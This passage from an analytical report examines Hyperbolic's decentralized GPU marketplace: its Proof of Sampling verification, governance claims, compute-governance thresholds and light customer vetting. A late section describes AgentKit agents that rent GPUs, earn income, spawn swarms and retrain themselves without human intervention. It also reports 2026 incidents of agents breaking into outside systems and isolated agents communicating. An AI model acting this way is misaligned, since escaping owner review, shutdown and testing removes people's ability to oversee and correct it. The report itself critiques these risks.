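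To address this problem, Zhang and Wang propose giving both servers the same random seed and replacing the chip's usual arithmetic with slower, fully repeatable methods. They don't measure how much slower the model would run, which matters for a company that competes on price.

Alves and colleagues make a model's answers exactly repeatable by fixing the GPU type and software for each request, so a checker can compare them character by character. This works against Hyperbolic's plan to pool many kinds of hardware, because only owners of the same chip can check each other. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead fix the order of the additions, and they got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. The result is promising, but they ran each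 model on a single GPU, and Llama 3.1 405B needs several.

Karvonen and colleagues take a more practical approach that allows for small differences. The checker uses the same random seed as the supplier and runs the supplier's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each token, the checker measures how far the supplier's choice falls short of the one the trusted copy would have made. When the supplier is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and most mismatches are near-ties. A supplier that secretly rounds the weights to 4 bits produces larger gaps, and the method detects this almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

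Subtler changes take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, which is more than most single answers contain. If answers average 400 tokens and PoSP checks 0.735% of them, a supplier would produce about 1,700 answers before the checker had 5,000 tokens to test. A busy supplier might do that in an hour. PoSP could therefore work with this kind of test, but it would have to base fines on a supplier's record over time instead of a single mismatch. A supplier that cheated only occasionally would be harder to catch.

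### Whether anyone used it

Hyperbolic's statements about PoSP conflict. In February 2025, Hyperbolic promised it "soon" in *The Rise of the Open-Source AI Stack*. By April, in a longer explanation of the protocol, the company described it as working and said it had "solved the trust problem in decentralized AI".

The strongest claim comes from EigenLayer's side, where EigenCloud's *AVS Spotlight* says PoSP drastically reduces the risk of fraud with a computing overhead of 0.735%. That number comes from the paper's worked example, which assumes a fine and a level of collusion, rather than from a measurement. The post doesn't give the number of answers checked, mismatches found or fines paid. There is no public evidence that PoSP ever checked a paying customer's answer, or that any supplier ever paid a fine.

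### What a matching answer proves

A successful check is good evidence that the supplier ran the stated model on the user's question, but it does not test whether the answer is true or the model is safe. If Llama 3.1 405B gives dangerous medical advice, a second honest server will give the same advice and the hashes will match. A check also cannot show that the customer had a legitimate reason to ask.

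PoSP also can't check the companies that Carlson-Wee complained about, because every server needs a copy of the model to repeat the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't share their closed models with outsiders. Karvonen and colleagues' method has the same limit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers of models, including closed ones, by comparing their answers with a reference "fingerprint". This can expose a dishonest reseller, but it is little help if the suspect is the model's maker.

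PoSP mainly solves a problem that Hyperbolic created by using strangers' machines. Zhang and Wang more or less concede this when they write that users may trust a company like OpenAI because it has a reputation to protect, whereas a decentralized network has to earn trust through verification.

Secure hardware could also allow checks on closed models without requiring providers to publish their weights. Recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which software is running there. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. However, the provider would have to agree to use the hardware, and customers would have to trust Nvidia.

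PoSP also weakens privacy because it sends some questions to a second server and, in a dispute, broadcasts the question to the whole network. A hospital could hardly accept that for patient records. Alves and colleagues avoid this exposure by encrypting questions and repeating the work inside secure hardware.

### Sharing control

Even perfect checks would leave one company in charge of the network. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish between democratizing AI's use, development, benefits and governance, and warn against treating wider access as if it were all four.

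Hyperbolic's largest contribution was to widen the use of AI by hosting open models cheaply. It also helped people develop AI by renting out GPUs, but the fine-tuning service it called "upcoming" in early 2025 was still described that way in November 2026. It shared benefits by paying people who supplied chips. A Hyperbolic page still online in August 2025 also described plans to sell tokens that would pay out a share of AI agents' revenue, as well as fractions of GPUs. These plans would have rewarded people with money to invest, which is a narrow way of sharing AI's benefits.

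Governance got the least attention. The same page said that Hyperbolic's blockchain would "facilitate settlement and governance", but not who would vote, what they would vote on, or whether the company would have to obey the result. If votes came with tokens, the largest holders would have the most say. Meanwhile, Hyperbolic described its network as having a central "sun cluster" that "governs and sustains" the others, much like the Monarch server that handles rentals.

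Hyperbolic's blockchain and token seem never to have launched. In July 2024, SiliconANGLE listed launching PoSP on the blockchain among the company's immediate next steps. That December, McGrath reported that the blockchain and token would launch in 2025, while The Block's *Variant and Polychain Capital lead $12 million Series A* (2024) said only that the company would launch a blockchain "eventually". In November 2026, Hyperbolic published a history of its products that runs from Hyper-dOS to Forge and a new inference service called Flux. It doesn't mention a blockchain, a token or PoSP.

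### How the wording changed

Hyperbolic also rewrote *The Rise of the Open-Source AI Stack*. A copy saved in June 2025 differs from Hyperbolic's version of November 2026 in several places:

| Subject | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an open future needs | "can only be achieved through decentralization" | "requires better access to compute" |
| Structure | Four layers of "Decentralized AI" | Three layers of "Open-Access AI" |
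| Proof of Sampling | Promised "soon" in the fourth layer | Absent, along with the layer |
| First item the infrastructure enables | "Collective Governance" | "Market Visibility" |
| The future the company is committed to | "universally accessible, verified, and collectively governed" | "more accessible, verifiable, and open" |

The old version made the very strong claim that open AI requires decentralization. The new version's goal is only better access to compute, which an ordinary cloud company could provide. Verification is still a general aim, but the new version includes no method for it.

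The company's announcement of its July 2024 funding shows a similar difference. In the version Hyperbolic had online in June 2026, Carlson-Wee praises openness and affordable compute but doesn't mention auditing tech giants. That version also leaves out the plan for a blockchain, though it still includes PoSP.

### The Global Compute Grid

In October 2026, Hyperbolic announced a "Global Compute Grid" where suppliers and customers could buy, sell and resell GPU capacity. The company compares it to electricity, with customers drawing what they need and selling back any excess. It plans to add prices that move with demand, and to act as a market maker, a trader that keeps offering to buy and sell so that others can always trade.

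The August 2025 page had already proposed much of this as a "GPU Exchange", built on Hyperbolic's blockchain, where people could trade GPU hours like commodities. The Grid would instead be built on Forge, the company's own control software.

The Grid would still draw on chips from many owners, but Hyperbolic would run the market. If it also traded there, it would have a new conflict of interest, because it could see other traders' orders and might influence which capacity was eligible for sale. PoSP couldn't address that conflict. A supplier who suspected Hyperbolic of favoring its own trades would need access to trading records and an independent body to complain to.

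## Objections from AI safety and compute governance

Hyperbolic wants to end the concentration of AI compute, but some AI safety researchers see that concentration as one of the few things that make AI governable. If developers can train the most dangerous models only in a few enormous data centers, governments know where to look and whom to ask. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) acknowledges that concentration gives governments this power, then proposes a training method that "attacks this bottleneck directly".

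### Why some researchers want compute to stay controllable

Compute governance means using control over chips and cloud services to monitor, limit or direct AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and very hard to take back, but chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Owners can deny access to their chips, and officials can count chips and measure how much computing they do. Only a few companies can design and make the best chips.

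Hyperbolic's marketplace mainly affects cloud providers' power to refuse customers, because a customer whom Amazon turns away can try a broker with many suppliers. It doesn't change who makes the chips or make data centers harder to spot from the air.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies record who uses large amounts of compute, verify who they are, and cut off those who break the rules. This is roughly what airlines do for aviation security when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used. The cloud company would need to see the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer was training on.

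These papers discuss compute in general, not Hyperbolic, and were written before training over the internet had made much progress. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant data centers, from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their machines with nobody in charge. Decentralized training would leave a regulator with no obvious company to contact. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concluded that rules aimed at large data centers will not be enough on their own, and recommended adding chip tracking and whistleblowing.

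Decentralized training is still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within ten years. It also cites a skeptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computing in general. That objection is strong against rules for every GPU but weaker against Sastry and colleagues' proposal, which would exempt small-scale use.

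Hyperbolic's customers mostly rent machines housed together in a data center, so the company resembles an ordinary cloud provider more than a network with no central operator. The safety question is whether anyone vets the customers.

### What 1,000 rented GPUs can do

Laws on AI training usually set a threshold in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. In a 30-day month, which has about 2.6 million seconds, 1,000 H100s would do:

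1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations

Rahman lists the main legal and proposed thresholds as of May 2026. The two lowest come from an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The costs below are based on the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

| Threshold | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed international ban on larger fine-tuning runs | 10²³ | 3 days | $190,000 |
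| Proposed international ban on larger training runs | 10²⁴ | 29 days | $1.9 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 9½ months | $19 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 8 years | $190 million |

Running 1,000 H100s for a month would use a tenth of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold and a hundredth of that needed to reach California's. Most of Hyperbolic's customers use far less. When Hyperbolic moved its marketplace from closed testing to beta, around the start of 2025, it said it had rented out just over 33,000 GPU hours in total. Even if every hour had been on an H100, that would come to about 5 × 10²² operations, or 0.5% of the EU threshold.

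However, the same month of computing would exceed the largest decentralized training runs that Epoch AI found, which used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. For now, a customer with $2 million can rent more compute than the volunteer networks that worry regulators have used in a training run.

A customer that stays under the thresholds could still pose a risk, because it could be splitting a large run among several providers, each of which would see only its own part. Kryś and colleagues warn that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with this. Hyperbolic could help by sharing records with other providers, but it could not solve the problem alone.

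A customer can also start from a model someone else trained. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would take 1,000 H100s about three years. Anyone can download the model and adapt it with a tiny fraction of that compute. Some will adapt it for medicine or for a language it handles badly, and others may try to remove its safety training, but these jobs look much alike to an outside observer.

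Compute can also be used to run a model at scale. Kimi K3's weights fit on three eight-chip servers, so 1,000 H100s could hold about 40 copies, each serving many users or agents at once. This involves no training, so a training threshold would miss it. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that such thresholds may become less useful as AI's performance depends more on inference.

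Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately spread its abilities everywhere, because most people can't afford the machines to run it at scale. This is almost exactly Hyperbolic's slogan, "Open source does not mean open access." Hyperbolic considers this gap an injustice, while Kryś and colleagues consider it a safeguard because it lets governments intervene after the weights are out. If Hyperbolic makes compute cheap and easy to get, it will weaken that safeguard unless it does some of the checking itself.

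### What Hyperbolic asks of its customers

Hyperbolic requires little information from new customers. They can rent GPUs after verifying an email address and depositing at least $5 through the payment company Stripe, according to Hyperbolic's *Getting Started* guide. Free users have to verify a phone number before they can send questions to a hosted model, according to its *Account Management* page. Neither page describes a check on who the customer is or what the GPUs are for. Hyperbolic may run checks that it doesn't advertise, and a card payment at least leaves a bank record.

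Hyperbolic presents the ease of renting GPUs as a selling point. In November 2026 its homepage promised "Zero Quota Limit" on rentals and quoted a customer who had obtained a cluster of H200s without a sales call or quota approval. Quotas partly serve to ration scarce chips, but they also make a provider look at a customer before renting out a large number of chips.

For a while, starting in January 2025, customers could also pay Hyperbolic in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar. In its *Crypto Payments* guide, Hyperbolic told customers to register a wallet address and send funds from it. The transfers are public, but they show the sender's wallet address rather than a name. Hyperbolic's *Platform Overview* still listed this option in April 2026, but the sign-up guide from later that year mentions only Stripe.

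Hyperbolic also keeps few records of what customers do with hosted models. Its *Privacy FAQ* says that it discards each question as soon as the model has answered and never trains on it. This benefits companies with trade secrets, but it also means that if someone used a hosted model to plan a crime, Hyperbolic would have no transcript to give investigators. Hyperbolic's *Security and Compliance* page says that the company also wipes a rented machine's data when the rental ends.

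Strong privacy is compatible with the oversight that Heim and colleagues want. Their scheme relies on billing and usage data, which Hyperbolic needs anyway to charge customers. A provider could know who owned an account and that it had used 1,000 GPUs for a month without reading any prompts.

Hyperbolic's own pages are inconsistent about its security credentials. The April overview listed compliance with SOC 2, a standard for how firms protect customers' data, among its features. According to a July copy of the security page, Hyperbolic was still pursuing certification. Certification would be evidence of how well Hyperbolic protects its customers, but not much evidence of whether it prevents them from harming others.

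### AgentKit and AI agents that rent their own GPUs

Hyperbolic departed furthest from the safety researchers' views with AgentKit, software for AI agents that it released in December 2024. These agents are models that carry out tasks by using other programs. With AgentKit, an agent could look through the available GPUs, choose one, buy credits with stablecoins, rent the machine and log in, all "without human intervention", according to Hyperbolic.

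Hyperbolic said enthusiastically that agents could start and coordinate "swarms" of other agents, and could rent GPUs to retrain themselves whenever they saw a need to improve. In a January 2025 post, it described agents that would earn money from trading, gaming and prediction markets and spend it on their own inference. In the beta announcement, it said that agents could use compute "to pursue their own goals".

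Someone worried about losing control of AI would probably want to prevent all of this. An agent that runs out of money or computing power normally has to go back to its owner, who can review what it has been doing and decide whether to continue. An agent that earns its own income and rents its own machines may never have to. If it also starts other agents, they could keep running after its owner shuts it down. And if it retrains itself, safety tests run on the earlier version may no longer apply.

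Hyperbolic discusses none of this in its posts, which present human involvement as a constraint to remove. In its AgentKit announcement, the company said it had removed "the final barrier" to agents operating independently.

The product was much more modest than the posts. Hyperbolic's main demonstration was an agent that managed a validator (a computer that helps confirm transactions) on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. By April 2025, only 99 people had starred Hyperbolic's AgentKit code on GitHub, which suggests limited interest. Agents at the time were also poor at long tasks, and one that tried to improve itself would probably have wasted its owner's money.

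Later events have weakened that last reassurance. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case that July, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other. Nobody has linked these incidents to Hyperbolic or AgentKit, but they show that capable agents can act together in ways their developers did not intend, which makes it more dangerous to give them money and machines without supervision.

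Hyperbolic's homepage no longer talks about AI "lives" and swarms, but it still advertises GPUs that agent software can launch and manage. The company's documentation from July 2026 describes a Hyperbolic server that lets AI agents rent GPUs and run work on them "autonomously". Many uses of this are mundane. For example, a programmer may want an agent to test code on a GPU overnight without having to wake up to approve the rental. A spending limit and a named person responsible for the account would keep most of that convenience and remove much of the risk.

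Kryś and colleagues worry most about networks with no off-switch, where nobody could stop an agent even after discovering that it was dangerous. Hyperbolic has an off-switch because every rental goes through its central server, which can already stop machines when an account runs out of credit. If the company noticed a dangerous agent, it could stop the machines running it in the same way.

### Concentrated control as a danger

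In July and August 2026, several technology leaders published rival plans for advanced AI, which Axios sorted by what each leader feared. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them, as did more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed a petition for tools to slow development.

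Hyperbolic's founding texts side with Huang and Zuckerberg. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said "I'm personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raised. The argument is worth taking seriously even for people who distrust him. Someone who wants to seize power in a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. Rules that confined the best AI to a few companies and governments for safety reasons could therefore make it easier to seize power.

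Compute governance would also create tools that a bad government could abuse, for example by using a power meant for cutting off terrorists' GPUs against a newspaper. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposal.

Companies could also abuse the role. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI developers are hyperscalers or have close partnerships with one. If those clouds had to inspect large training runs, some startups would have to reveal their plans to a competitor. Anthropic's abandoned policy of quietly worsening answers for suspected rivals shows that AI companies can be tempted to use their position against competitors. An independent broker that builds no frontier model of its own would have less reason to misuse what it learned, which is a good argument for having companies like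 Hyperbolic in the market.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, objects in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that spreading models widely won't empower people if Meta and a few others control the machines that run them. Mark Zuckerberg proposes to auction compute to Meta's paying users, but Meta would still decide how much to offer and on what terms. Hyperbolic could make the same criticism, though Goodman's remedies are mostly public ones: rules requiring cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination, publicly owned compute, and disclosure of who gets capacity and at what price.

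A duty to serve everyone on fair terms is compatible with checking who they are. US airlines have to carry the public without unreasonable discrimination, but they still ask for identification, and a GPU marketplace could do the same. Some brokers already set conditions for entry. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* require users of its GPU-matching service to register with a business email address. Even this light check would shut out hobbyists and unaffiliated researchers, whom Hyperbolic says it wants to help. Checking only large rentals would be fairer. For example, Hyperbolic could verify the identity of anyone renting more than 100 GPUs at once, which would exempt a student renting one H100.

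So the two fears conflict less over Hyperbolic than they would over a network with no operator. Many owners can supply the chips, which limits any one owner's power, while a broker keeps records of the largest users. But the broker then becomes a gatekeeper, so customers would need a way to appeal if it refused them.

### What the law requires

The main compute thresholds in force apply to model developers. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires developers above 10²⁶ to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A customer who crossed either threshold on Hyperbolic's GPUs would have to comply with these rules, but Hyperbolic would not take on the same duties by renting out the chips.

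The US came closest to regulating the rental itself under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but the order ended a year later. The proposed identity checks kept part of their legal basis, because they also rested on an order about cyberattacks that President Trump had signed in January 2021.

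Such rules could apply to a GPU broker like Hyperbolic, which rents out its suppliers' machines. Heim and colleagues focus on companies that own and operate data centers, but they extend their discussion to services that give customers enough control over the hardware to decide what to run on it. Hyperbolic's GPU rentals fit that description, though its inference service, which offers ready-made models, would not. Although the 2024 proposal was about foreign customers, a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer.

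Export controls were designed to stop certain countries from buying advanced chips, but customers abroad can also use chips remotely while the hardware stays in the United States. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. Such a law would matter more to Hyperbolic than the training thresholds do, because it could apply to a rental of any size if the customer was in a restricted country or worked for a restricted company. Hyperbolic would have difficulty defending such a rental if it had collected only an email address and a $5 deposit.

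Identity checks would also change what AgentKit could offer. An agent that pays from its own wallet has no identity documents, so a person or company would have to register the account in their own name and take responsibility for what the agent did.
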